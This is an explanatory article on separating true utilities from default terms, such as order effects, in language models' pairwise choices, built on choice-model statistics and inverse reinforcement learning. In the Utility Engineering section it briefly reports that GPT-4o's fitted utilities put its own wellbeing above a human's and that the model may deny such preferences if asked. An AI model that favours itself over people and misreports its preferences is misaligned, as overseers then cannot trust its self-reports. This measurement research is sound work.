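# Identifiability of utilities and default terms in language models' pairwise choices

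## What are a utility and a default in a language model's choice between two options?

A language model is a program that produces text one piece at a time. To find out what a model favours, researchers often give it a pairwise choice, which is a prompt that offers two options and asks the model to pick one. They repeat the question, count the answers, and do the same for many other pairs. From the counts they work out a utility for each option, which is a number that is higher for options the model picks more often, other things equal. Psychologists have used paired comparisons to measure attitudes since the 1920s, and people use the same statistics to rank chess players and sports teams.

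The counts also reflect factors that have little to do with how much the model favours an option. Some models tend to choose whichever option comes first, or the more elaborate of two texts. A default term is anything that shifts the choice but isn't part of the difference between the two utilities.

### From a prompt to a probability

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. After reading a prompt, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. If the prompt asks for "A" or "B", the choice depends on the logits of those two tokens. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by dividing each one by a setting called temperature, raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each result, and dividing each of the values this gives by their sum. The program then draws the next token at random with these probabilities.

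For a choice between two labels the sum cancels, as the economists Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, set out:

P(A) / P(B) = exp[ (logit of A − logit of B) / temperature ]

The natural logarithm of the left-hand side is the log-odds of choosing A over B. At a temperature of 1, it equals A's logit minus B's. Log-odds of zero mean that both options are equally likely, and swapping the roles of A and B changes only the sign.

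| Probability of A | Odds (A to B) | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | −2.20 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 73% | 2.7 | 1.00 |
| 82% | 4.6 | 1.52 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 99 | 4.60 |

The same increase in log-odds changes the probability by different amounts depending on the starting point. Raising the log-odds from 0 to 1 moves the probability from 50% to 73%, while raising them from 3 to 4 moves it only from 95% to 98%. The probability also depends on temperature. A logit gap of 1 gives 73% at temperature 1, 88% at temperature 0.5 and 62% at temperature 2.

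An open-weight model is one whose parameters the developer has published, so anyone can read its logits from a single run. With a closed model, researchers usually have to ask the same question many times and count the answers. They also have to do this when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, because the final scores for "A" and "B" then depend on the reasoning it happened to write.

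### Random utility

If utilities alone settled every choice, a model would always pick the option with the higher utility. Random utility models account for mixed answers by adding noise. Each option has a fixed part and a random part, and the option with the higher total wins. Buchanan and Foster prove that softmax is such a model. The logit is the fixed part. The random part follows a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, and the temperature sets its spread. When the answer is one token, all the randomness comes from the sampling step. However, the proof concerns the labels "A" and "B" in one particular prompt. Treating the logit of "A" as the utility of the option labeled "A" requires further assumptions.

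Two random utility models appear throughout this literature. In the one that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone introduced in 1927, each option's utility varies from one occasion to the next along a normal curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing i over j is then

P(i over j) = Φ[ (μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²) ]

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal curve that lies below a value. The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952, is simpler. The log-odds of choosing i over j equal uᵢ − uⱼ, the difference of the two utilities.

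Zero has no natural meaning in either model. Adding 5 to every utility leaves the differences between utilities, and therefore the choice probabilities, unchanged. The analyst therefore needs a normalisation, which is a convention for fixing what the data don't determine. A common one sets the average utility to zero. An outcome with a utility of −1 is then below the average for that list of outcomes, but the model might still choose it over nothing. A different list would give the same outcome a different utility.

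According to *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning from preference data, the condition for Bradley-Terry data to determine the utilities up to this constant is that the comparison graph is strongly connected. This means that however one divides the options into two groups, at least one option in each group has beaten an option in the other. If nobody compared the foods on a list with the jobs on it, one could raise the utilities of all the foods by any fixed amount without contradicting any answer.

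The unit of utility differs between the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models. In the Bradley-Terry model, a utility difference of 1 means log-odds of 1, or a 73% chance of choosing the option with the higher utility. In Thurstone's model, the unit depends on the spread of the noise. Doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so the analyst must also fix the spread. A difference of 1 between two means gives an 84% choice probability if the two variances add up to 1, and 69% if they add up to 4.

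### The default term

Adding a default to the Bradley-Terry model gives

log-odds of choosing i over j = (utility of i − utility of j) + default term

A positive default favours i and a negative one favours j. Suppose that i has a utility 0.5 above that of j, and that the model has a default of 1.5 towards the first slot, where i appears. The log-odds of picking i are then 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.0, so the model picks i 88% of the time. Without the default, it would pick i 62% of the time.

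Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, use a more detailed version for models that judge which of two answers is better. They write the log-odds as the sum of the difference in quality, a constant for the answer in the first slot, and a coefficient times the difference in some visible feature, such as elaboration. Buchanan and Foster also include a constant for the option labelled A. Both papers assume that defaults add up on the log-odds scale, which is convenient but could be wrong.

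Economists do not always separate utility from default in the same way. The statistics package Stata implements McFadden's choice model with a separate intercept for each alternative and includes that intercept in the utility. A constant pull towards one option has the same value in the equation whether it is called part of the utility or a default.

Defaults come in three kinds. One is an order effect, which favours the option in a particular position, whatever that option is. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between first names, between numbers and between invented city names. They presented each pair in both orders and under 50 wordings of the question. When choosing between first names, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the one listed first in 82% of comparisons, compared with 51% to 57%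 for the other four models.

An item default is tied to a particular option by its wording, length or familiarity. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini pairs of answers with equal content, one terse and one more elaborate, and the model picked the elaborate answer every time. Obvious filler had the opposite effect, so length alone does not explain the result.

It is not always clear whether a pull of this kind is a default or part of the utility. When two answers have the same content, elaboration is plainly irrelevant to their value. But on four of the five models that Blumer and colleagues tested, names beginning with a vowel won about 75% of their comparisons with names that did not, and the sound of a name may be a large part of what there is to like about it. The analyst has to decide what counts as the option and what counts as its presentation before the equation is useful.

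A prompt default favours an option under one prompt or task setting and not under another. Blumer and colleagues used 50 wordings, one of which asked which of the two names the model "would put first". Gemini 2.5 Flash overwhelmingly answered with the name that came first in the alphabet, presumably because the question reads like a request to sort. Different kinds of default can also combine. For example, phrasing prompts as commands seemed to strengthen the tendency to choose the option listed first.

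Careful studies now guard against several defaults at once. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), for example, describes an experiment that used both option orders, reworded prompts and randomised option labels.

### What it means for a utility difference to be identifiable

A quantity is identifiable from the choice probabilities if no two different values of it predict the same probabilities. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) defines the idea for any kind of data. The observed data identify a quantity if it has the same value in every state of affairs that would produce exactly those data.

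Identifiability is defined for one quantity at a time. In a Bradley-Terry model without defaults, the difference between two utilities is identifiable, but the individual utilities are not, because adding the same constant to all of them leaves the choice probabilities unchanged.

Basse and Bojinov use squaring as an illustration. Someone who learns that the square of a number is 4 cannot tell whether the number is 2 or −2, and measuring the square to more decimal places does not help. If they also know that the number is positive, they can conclude that it is 2. Identification depends on assumptions like this as well as on data, and a different assumption can give a different answer from the same data.

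Sampling noise is a separate problem, which more answers can reduce. Suppose a model's true probability of picking i is 70%, which is 0.85 in log-odds. Twenty independent answers estimate the log-odds with a standard error of about 0.49, and 2,000 answers reduce it to about 0.05. But the estimate would approach 0.85 even if the utility difference were zero and the whole 0.85 were a default, so more of these answers can't separate the two. The economist Tjalling Koopmans, whom Basse and Bojinov credit with the term "identifiability" in 1949, reserved it for limits that remain "even from an infinite number of observations".

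Xu and colleagues ran into such a limit with real models. Collecting 26 times as many comparisons added no information about how much of an answer's apparent quality was real and how much came from elaboration. Problems like this require a different kind of comparison or an assumption from outside the data.

### *Utility Engineering*

Several papers from 2026 start from one study and test its conclusions. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) investigated whether language models have values in any meaningful sense. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, ranging from trivial ones ("You receive a kayak") to very large ones, such as an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. They then presented a model with two outcomes as options A and B, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as a reply.

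The main text reports 18 open-weight and 5 proprietary models, and an appendix lists 33, from Qwen models with half a billion parameters to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For most experiments, the team gave each prompt to a model ten times at temperature 1. They presented the two options in both orders and pooled the answers, so a model that answers "A" in both orders counts as indifferent.

Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, which is too many to ask about them all. The team started with a random selection of pairs, then repeatedly added pairs whose outcomes had similar fitted utilities and had appeared in few comparisons. They fitted Thurstone's model to the results, with a mean and a variance for each outcome.

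Mazeika and colleagues report that preferences become more coherent as models grow. Larger models gave more decisive answers, and their answers changed less when the same pair was presented differently. Cycles, in which a model picks x over y, y over z and z over x, fell below 1% of sampled triples for the largest models. In larger models, the fitted utilities also predicted held-out choices more accurately, and the utility of a gamble came closer to the probability-weighted average utility of its possible results. The team concluded that value systems "emerge" in language models and do more than repeat biases in the training data.

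Their best-known results are exchange rates, which express how much of one outcome a model's fitted utilities treat as worth a given amount of another. For outcomes of the form "N units of X", they fitted the curve

utility = a × ln(N) + b

with separate values of a and b for each good, and then looked for the quantities at which two goods had equal utility. By this calculation GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Its utilities also placed its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The team adds that the same model may deny such preferences if someone asks it outright.

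The basic fit also holds for newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the procedure on seven, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, and finds a mean accuracy of 94.4% on held-out choices. The interpretation of that fit has less support. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) found that strengthening the feature that made an option attractive often failed to raise its win rate steadily, though less often when the model reasoned first. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) found that exchange rates change with the task in which the choice appears.

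Fitted utilities that contained item defaults would also give high accuracy and few cycles. Suppose a familiar phrase adds a fixed amount to an option's score in every comparison. Ranking the options by utility plus that amount produces no more cycles than ranking them by utility alone, and it predicts held-out choices just as well. Accuracy also depends only on which option wins, while exchange rates depend on the size of the differences in utility.

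Small errors in those differences can change the exchange rate between two goods a great deal. If the goods share the same slope a, the exchange rate is e raised to the power of the difference in b divided by a. With an illustrative slope of 0.5, a difference in b of only 1.15 produces a tenfold exchange rate. An item default of 0.35 attached only to a country's name would double or halve the rate.

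## Can a choice probability alone fix the utility difference?

Suppose a model picks option i over option j 73.1% of the time. Its log-odds are 1, and the equation for a choice with a default becomes

1 = utility difference + default term

One equation can't determine two unknowns. Whatever the utility difference is, some default makes the sum come to 1. Here are three of the solutions:

| Utility difference (i minus j) | Default term (towards i) | Log-odds | Probability of i | Option with the higher utility |
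|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 73.1% | i |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 73.1% | neither |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | 73.1% | j |

The probability alone therefore doesn't determine which option has the higher utility. If the analyst also knows that the default is at most 0.5 in either direction, the utility difference lies between 0.5 and 1.5, so i has the higher utility. If the limit is 2, the difference could be anywhere from −1 to 3. Defaults that large are realistic. In the 27 runs that *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examines, models chose the first-listed text between 10.9% and 92.3% of the time. If the texts were otherwise evenly matched, these rates imply defaults from −2.1 to 2.5 in log-odds.

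### More samples, other temperatures and direct access to logits

Taking more samples makes the estimate of the sum more precise but doesn't separate its terms, and reading the token probabilities has the same limit. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) compares the two methods in a simulated market for nappies, with 1,000 runs at each temperature. At temperature 1, sampled choices and token probabilities gave nearly the same average market share for Pampers, but the sampled choices varied much more. Using token probabilities therefore takes far fewer runs, but both methods estimate the same quantity.

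Changing the sampling temperature might look more promising, because it changes the choice probabilities themselves. However, temperature divides the whole sum:

log-odds at temperature T = (utility difference + default term) / T

Every row of the table therefore predicts the same choice probability at any given temperature, so measuring at more temperatures only gives the same equation again. At temperatures near zero, the model picks i almost every time. That can look like a firm preference for i, even if j has the higher utility and a default of 2 in favor of i outweighs that difference.

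This rescaling of the log-odds by temperature is exact only when the answer is a single token sampled from the full distribution. As *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) explains, a model with reasoning switched on generates many tokens before it answers. Temperature affects those tokens too, so the log-odds of the final answer need not change in proportion. An analyst could learn something about the default term from a deviation from proportionality only by assuming how reasoning affects both the default term and the utility difference.

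Buchanan and Foster treat the logits of open-weight models as a utility index, which economists normally have to estimate but can observe here. They write each logit as a multiple of the option's utility plus a term that is the same for every token under a given prompt. Subtracting one logit from another cancels this shared term, but it does not cancel a bias towards the label "A", which raises only one of the two logits.

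Their own tests, in which models chose between financial assets, suggest that this matters. Moving an asset to another place in the menu could change the value a model attached to it. Adding a third asset that was plainly worse than one of the others could also change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two to the other. Neither would happen if a logit measured only how much the model favours an asset. The logit gap exactly measures the sum of the utility difference and the default term, not the utility difference alone.

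### The default as a prior policy

A default need not be a quirk of layout. An agent may have a prior policy, meaning the probabilities with which it would choose before weighing the options at hand, and may find it costly to depart from them. Let q be the prior probability of choosing i, p the probability the agent settles on, and λ (lambda) the cost of departing from the prior. The agent picks p to maximise

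p·uᵢ + (1 − p)·uⱼ − λ [ p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ]

The first two terms are the expected utility. The expression in brackets is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when p equals q and grows as the two move apart. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to p is zero:

uᵢ − uⱼ − λ [ ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(q/(1 − q)) ] = 0

Rearranging gives

log-odds of i over j = (uᵢ − uⱼ)/λ + ln( q/(1 − q) )

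The last term is the default, which equals the log-odds of the prior policy. With more than two options, the agent chooses each one in proportion to its prior probability times exp(utility/λ). Ortega (2026), in *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*, notes that this solution is unique, so a given prior, λ and set of utilities always produce the same choice probabilities. However, different combinations of prior and utilities can produce the same choice probabilities. For example, the agent chooses i 73.1% of the time with a prior of 50% and a scaled utility difference of 1, a prior of 73.1% and a difference of 0, or a prior of 88.1% and a difference of −1.

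The economists Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, reached the same formula from a different starting point. Their decision maker doesn't know what each option will pay and can find out only at a cost. The cost is proportional to the expected fall in uncertainty, or roughly to the number of yes-or-no questions the decision maker asks. They prove that the best strategy is to choose option i with probability

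P(i) = wᵢ·exp(vᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ wⱼ·exp(vⱼ/λ)

where vᵢ is what option i actually pays and wᵢ is the probability of choosing it before learning anything. If information is free, the decision maker always takes the best option. If it is infinitely expensive, the actual payoffs have no effect, and the decision maker takes whichever option looked best in advance. If nothing distinguishes the options in advance, the weights are equal and the default disappears.

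The weights that produce this default are part of the best strategy. An option that usually has a high payoff gets a high weight, and relying on the weight saves effort. But the weights depend on λ, the cost of information, as well as on prior beliefs, so an analyst who changes λ or multiplies all the payoffs by a constant can't assume that the default will stay the same.

The cost λ also differs from the sampling temperature. Given fixed weights, λ divides only the utility difference, while temperature divides both the utility difference and the default. Varying λ could therefore help to separate the utility difference from the default, if the weights stayed fixed and some feature of a prompt were known to act as λ.

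The same formula describes a common way of training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model to maximize a reward, which scores its answers, minus a penalty for KL divergence from a reference model, usually the same model before this stage of training. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) gives the optimum, at which the trained model's probability for an answer is proportional to the reference model's probability times exp(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. Multiplying the reward and β by the same number leaves these probabilities unchanged, so even with a known reference model, the choices determine only the ratio of reward to β.

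### The log of the policy as a utility

Taking the logarithm of any set of choice probabilities gives utilities that fit them perfectly. In the running example, i gets a utility of ln(0.731) = −0.313 and j gets ln(0.269) = −1.313. The difference is 1, and softmax returns the original 73.1% and 26.9%. Taking logarithms would also give a perfect fit for a model that answered by slot alone.

Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove that for agents that make a series of decisions, the log of the observed policy is a reward that reproduces the policy exactly. They also describe every other reward that does so. For a one-off choice, these rewards differ from the log of the policy only by an amount that is the same for all options under a given prompt. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part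 II* (2026) traces the result to work by Magnac and Thesmar in 2002. Since the shared amount cancels when one option's utility is subtracted from another's, utility differences are identifiable if the agent is assumed to follow softmax with no default. This no longer holds if the analyst allows for an unknown default.

That decision can change the sign of the inferred reward difference. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives a trained model's implicit reward as β times the log of its probability divided by the reference model's probability. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) proves that β times the log of a model's probability, with no reference model, can represent the same rewards equally well. Suppose that β is 1, the reference model picks i 88.1% of the time and the trained model picks it 73.1% of the time. The implicit reward difference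 is −1 by the formula with the reference model and +1 by the formula without it. Both are correct, but the first measures the change from training, which moved the model towards j, and the second measures the trained model's own choices, which still favour i.

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses the model before alignment training as the default, then estimates the reward that explains how training changed the model's behaviour. In tests where the true reward was known, the estimated reward had a correlation of at least 0.89 with it. This is good evidence that the method can detect what a training run rewarded, but weaker evidence that it can detect everything a model favours, because it treats any preference the model had before that training as part of the default.

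### Armstrong and Mindermann's two results

The problem does not depend on defaults being additive. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general version for inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring what people want from what they do. They describe a person by a reward function, which scores actions in each situation, and a planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. An observer knows the person's complete policy, meaning what they would do in every situation, and wants to work out the reward function and planner behind it.

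Their first result is that any reward function is compatible with any policy. The one-line proof is that, for any policy, there is a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that policy. Such a planner would produce the same policy whether the reward function represented a love of money, a hatred of money or no preferences at all.

They then describe three pairs that fit any policy. Applied to a model that picks a kayak over a mug, they are:

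- The model values nothing, and its planner simply outputs "kayak".
- The model gives a reward of 1 to whatever it picks and 0 to everything else, and its planner maximises reward.
- The model gives a reward of −1 to whatever it picks and 0 to everything else, and its planner minimises reward.

The choice of pair matters in practice. Using earlier work by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that without assumptions about the planner, an AI acting on the person's behalf can't rule out serious failure. Whatever it does, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

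The second result is that preferring the simplest pair doesn't solve the problem, even though scientists often use simplicity to choose between theories that fit the data equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits must generate the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each of the three pairs above takes only a few extra instructions to build from the policy, so all three are close to the minimum.

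The same reasoning applies to the sign of the reward. Any pair that fits the behaviour has a counterpart in which the reward function is reversed and the planner reverses its input before using it. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour stays the same, and the program is only slightly longer. Simplicity is therefore little help in distinguishing what a person wants from its exact opposite. Running time doesn't help much either. The pair with no values runs about as fast as the policy, and Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a similar argument for the other two.

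Their remaining claim is less secure, and they call it a conjecture. They argue that the pair people would consider reasonable is much more complex than the minimum, because it has to record the size of every bias. For example, it would have to record why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. A critic can reply that the person's policy is equally complex, and that if it comes from a particular set of desires and biases, describing those might be the shortest way to generate it. Even then, the reversed pair would be only a few instructions longer, a small difference given that program length depends on the programming language.

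### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. These assumptions can't be derived from observation alone. People evidently share many of them, since they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. For a language model, one such assumption is that the slot an option occupies doesn't affect its value, which seems so natural that an analyst may assume it without noticing.

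An appendix gives an example in which looking inside the decision maker might help determine what it wants. Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls. She may want the money and expect to win because of her cards. Or she may want Bob to win, to flatter him, and expect to lose because of his confidence. The two reward functions are exact opposites, and both explain the call. If Alice were a computer program, reading its code could settle the question, because one version would estimate her chances from the cards and the other from Bob's behaviour. This assumes that the variables in the code mean what their names suggest.

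Predicting the next answer to the same prompt requires only the sum of utility and default, not the split between them. The post *preferences as an instinctive stance*, a follow-up to the paper, makes a related distinction between attributing beliefs and desires to something in order to predict it, as the philosopher Daniel Dennett described, and attributing preferences to it in order to satisfy them. The split between utility and default matters for satisfying preferences, and also for predicting choices in settings where the default may differ.

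### What redesigned choices can add

Although an experimenter can ask a language model almost anything, better questions need not solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann's first result holds even for an observer who knows what the agent would do in every situation, and who therefore knows the answer to every question an experimenter could ask. Watching an agent in enough environments can narrow down its rewards if the agent is known to be optimal, but this need not help if its planner is unknown.

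In terms of log-odds, each new prompt adds an equation, but it may also add an unknown. Two prompts about the same pair give

L₁ = utility difference + default₁

L₂ = utility difference + default₂

which is two equations with three unknowns. An assumption that links the two defaults, such as that reversing the order reverses the sign, makes the problem solvable.

Kristensen and Zhu (2026), in *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models*, study how far this approach can go for Matějka and McKay's model when the analyst doesn't know the decision maker's prior beliefs, which may be wrong. They prove that if the observed features of the choices vary enough, the analyst can still determine how those features affect payoffs. The analyst can also determine the prior if there are no unobserved differences between decision makers. If there are such differences, the analyst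 can determine the prior only if it is fairly close to the truth.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The decision maker must be rationally inattentive in the way the model describes, and some variables must affect one part of the model but not another. Kristensen and Zhu add that an analyst can learn very little with little structure and no such restrictions. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the rational inattention model is a normative assumption about the planner. It may be reasonable for shoppers, but applying it to a language model would require separate evidence.

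A small example shows an assumption at work. Take three options and show each pair once, always with the lower-numbered option first. Suppose the log-odds of picking the first-listed option are 1.0 for options 1 and 2, 1.0 for options 2 and 3, and 1.5 for options 1 and 3. If the pull towards the first slot is the same constant c for every pair, then

(L₁₂ + L₂₃) − L₁₃ = 2c − c = c = 0.5

The utility differences are therefore 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0. Three equations were enough to find them, so no pair had to be shown in the other order. If c may differ from pair to pair, there are five unknowns, and the three equations no longer have a unique solution. The method also can't detect an item default, because it enters every equation the same way a utility does.

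More data can at least test such an assumption. The log of the policy always fits because it can differ for every prompt, whereas one utility per option and one constant for the slot have to fit all the pairs at once. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* tests a consequence of this. If i usually beats j and j usually beats k, averaged over both orders, then i should beat k at least as often as i beats j and at least as often as j beats k. Seven open-weight models compared jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and atomic half-lives, and nearly every combination of model and task violated this condition by more than sampling noise could explain. In one case, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the old woman over the athlete. Three equations would still return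 a value for c from choices like these, but the utility model used to calculate it would be wrong.

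## Does showing the options in both orders separate the two terms?

Suppose a model's utility for option i is 1 higher than its utility for option j, and an order effect adds 2 to the log-odds of picking whichever option comes first. When i comes first, the log-odds of picking it are 1 + 2 = 3, and the model picks i 95.3% of the time. When i comes second, the log-odds are 1 − 2 = −1, and the model picks i 26.9% of the time.

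An analyst who has only these two percentages can work backwards from them. Let L₁ be the log-odds of picking i when it comes first, L₂ the log-odds when it comes second, and b the order effect. If reversing the order changes the sign of b and nothing else, then

L₁ = utility difference + b

L₂ = utility difference − b

These are two equations with two unknowns. Adding them removes b, and subtracting them removes the utility difference:

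utility difference = (L₁ + L₂) / 2 = (3 − 1) / 2 = 1

b = (L₁ − L₂) / 2 = (3 + 1) / 2 = 2

A strong order effect makes the estimate noisier, because answers carry little information about log-odds when the choice probability is near 0% or 100%. With 20 answers in each order, the utility difference in this example has a standard error of about 0.58, compared with about 0.36 for 40 answers from a model with the same utility difference and no order effect.

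The model behind these equations is nearly fifty years old. The statisticians Roger Davidson and Robert Beaver proposed it in 1977 for cases such as taste tests, where people may prefer a sample simply because they try it first. Sports statisticians use it for home advantage. As Butler and Whelan (2000) write it in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, each option has a positive "worth" π, and the probability of choosing i when it comes first is

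P(i over j) = γπᵢ / (γπᵢ + πⱼ)

Taking logarithms gives the equations above, with the utility equal to ln π and b equal to ln γ. An order effect of b = 2 multiplies the worth of the first option by about 7.4. Other versions add the advantage instead of multiplying by it. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) notes that in the multiplicative version the size of the order effect does not depend on the competitors' strength.

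### Which comparisons are enough

Separating the two terms doesn't always require showing every pair in both orders. In *DIAL*, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) study language models that judge which of two answers is better. They assume that b is the same for every pair and that the utilities average zero, and they prove that a set of comparisons determines both the utilities and the order effect if and only if it meets two conditions. The comparisons must connect all the options, so that a chain of compared pairs leads from any option to any other, and they must contain a cycle in which the order effects do not cancel.

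A cycle starts at one option, moves at each step to another that the model compared with the current one, and ends back at the start. Each step contributes the log-odds of choosing the option just left over the option just reached. In the sum of these log-odds, every utility appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the utilities cancel. The sum is therefore b times a whole number, which is the number of steps that leave a first-listed option minus the number that leave a second-listed one. If that whole number isn't zero, dividing the sum by it gives b.

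A pair shown in both orders is the shortest such cycle. The steps from i to j and back each start from the option listed first, so the sum is 2b. Any cycle with an odd number of steps, such as a triangle, also works, whatever the order of each pair, because an odd number of terms of +1 or −1 can't add up to zero.

A cycle with an even number of steps can fail to separate the utilities from the order effect. For example, suppose a model sees four options, P, Q, R and S, in the pairs (P, Q), (Q, R), (S, R) and (P, S), each in the order written. The path from P to Q to R to S and back to P has two steps that start at the first-listed option and two that start at the second-listed option, so the order effects cancel. Adding 2t, t, 0 and t to the utilities of P, Q, R and S, and subtracting t from the order effect b, leaves every choice probability unchanged for any t. The table compares a model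 with no preferences and an order effect of 1 to a model with clear preferences and no order effect.

| Pair, in the order presented | Log-odds of the first option: all utilities 0, b = 1 | Log-odds of the first option: utilities 2, 1, 0, 1, b = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| P, Q | 1 | 1 |
| Q, R | 1 | 1 |
| S, R | 1 | 1 |
| P, S | 1 | 1 |
| S, P (reversed) | 1 | −1 |

On the four original prompts, both models pick the first option 73.1% of the time, so repeating those prompts would never distinguish them. Reversing a single pair distinguishes them, because when S comes first, the model without preferences picks S over P 73.1% of the time and the other model does so only 26.9% of the time.

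The same failure can occur in a much larger study. If a researcher always lists foods first and jobs second, every cycle alternates between the two groups, so the order effects cancel. One could then raise the utility of every food by any amount and lower b by the same amount without changing any prediction. Choosing the order of each pair at random would almost certainly avoid this.

A few reversed pairs can be enough to correct for order effects. Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 models, with every pair shown in both orders. For the five models whose answers depended most on order, they discarded 95% of the reversed copies. A fit with an order effect for each model still predicted human votes about as well as before. A fit that pooled the models and ignored order did much worse.

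### What the method assumes about the order effect

If each pair appears in only one order, b must be the same across pairs, because the analyst uses one pair to correct another. With both orders, b can vary between pairs. It could be 2 for one pair and 0.5 for the next, and half the sum of each pair's log-odds would still give the right utility difference. Presenting every pair in both orders also tests whether b is constant. If it is, half the difference of the log-odds should be the same for all pairs, apart from sampling noise.

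Cai and colleagues simulated what happens when the analyst wrongly assumes a constant b. Ten options appeared in unbalanced orders, and the true order effect varied between pairs. As the standard deviation of that variation rose from 0 to 1, the typical error in the estimated average order effect rose from 0.039 to 0.114, compared with 0.679 when order was ignored. This is reassuring, but the simulated variation was random and unrelated to the utilities. Real order effects may depend on the utilities, which is why *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025) describes a constant order effect as an important limitation of the standard models. Language models' order effects do vary with how closely matched the options are.

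A more serious difficulty arises if the first slot helps one option more than the other. Suppose the first slot adds bᵢ to option i and bⱼ to option j. Then

L₁ = utility difference + bᵢ

L₂ = utility difference − bⱼ

Half the sum is now the utility difference plus (bᵢ − bⱼ)/2. The extra term looks exactly like a preference. These three models all pick i 95.3% of the time when it comes first and 26.9% when it comes second:

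| Utility difference (i minus j) | First-slot bonus for i | First-slot bonus for j | L₁ | L₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| −0.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 3 | −1 |

The calculation returns a utility difference of 1 for all three, although the second model is indifferent and the third prefers j.

Comparing more options helps to detect this problem. Butler and Whelan describe a version of the model for sport in which each team has one strength at home and another away, as if it were two teams. For a language model, each option would get one score for the first slot and another for the second. With at least three options and every pair shown in both orders, the choices determine all these scores up to a shared constant. If the gap between an option's two scores differs from one option to the next, the order effect isn't constant.

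However, we can't tell from the choices which of the scores is the utility. In the second row of the table, i leads j by 2 in first-slot scores and by 0 in second-slot scores. Half the sum of the log-odds is the average of these leads, 1. Treating that average as the utility difference is a natural normalisation for an analyst who has no reason to think that either slot is free of bias, but it doesn't follow from the data.

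Butler and Whelan add that a single home advantage often fits sports results, though perhaps only because there are too few games to show otherwise. Researchers can ask a language model as many questions as their budget allows, so they have less reason to leave the assumption of a single order effect untested. In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026) asked a model which of two texts was stronger on each of several features, and assumed the same order effect for all the features. Estimating a separate order effect for each feature barely changed the scores, given that the order of the texts was random. This supports a constant effect across features, but doesn't show that the first slot helps every text equally.

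### When a model always picks the same slot

If a model picks the first option every time, L₁ is infinite and L₂ is minus infinity, so half their sum is undefined. The estimate of b grows without limit, and almost any utilities would fit the choices.

For example, suppose b is 10. If the utility difference is 1, the model picks the first-listed option 99.998% of the time when that option is i, and 99.988% of the time when it is j. If the utility difference is −1, the percentages swap. With either utility difference, a researcher who collected 1,000 answers in each order would most likely see 2,000 choices of the first option. The utility difference is identifiable from the exact probabilities, but a realistic sample contains no usable information about it. Cai and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that their theorem does not guarantee a finite estimate from a finite sample.

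This happens with real models. In *OSCAR*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) reanalysed judgments in which 18 models compared answers to the same questions. When both orders of a pair were available, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B picked the first answer more than 99% of the time.

One remedy is to add a penalty that keeps the estimates finite. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) adds one to the home-advantage model, and *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025) describes standard software that fits an order effect and offers a similar correction. Liu and colleagues also used a penalty. But when two values fit the answers equally well, the penalty determines which one is estimated, so a finite estimate from such a model is not evidence of a preference.

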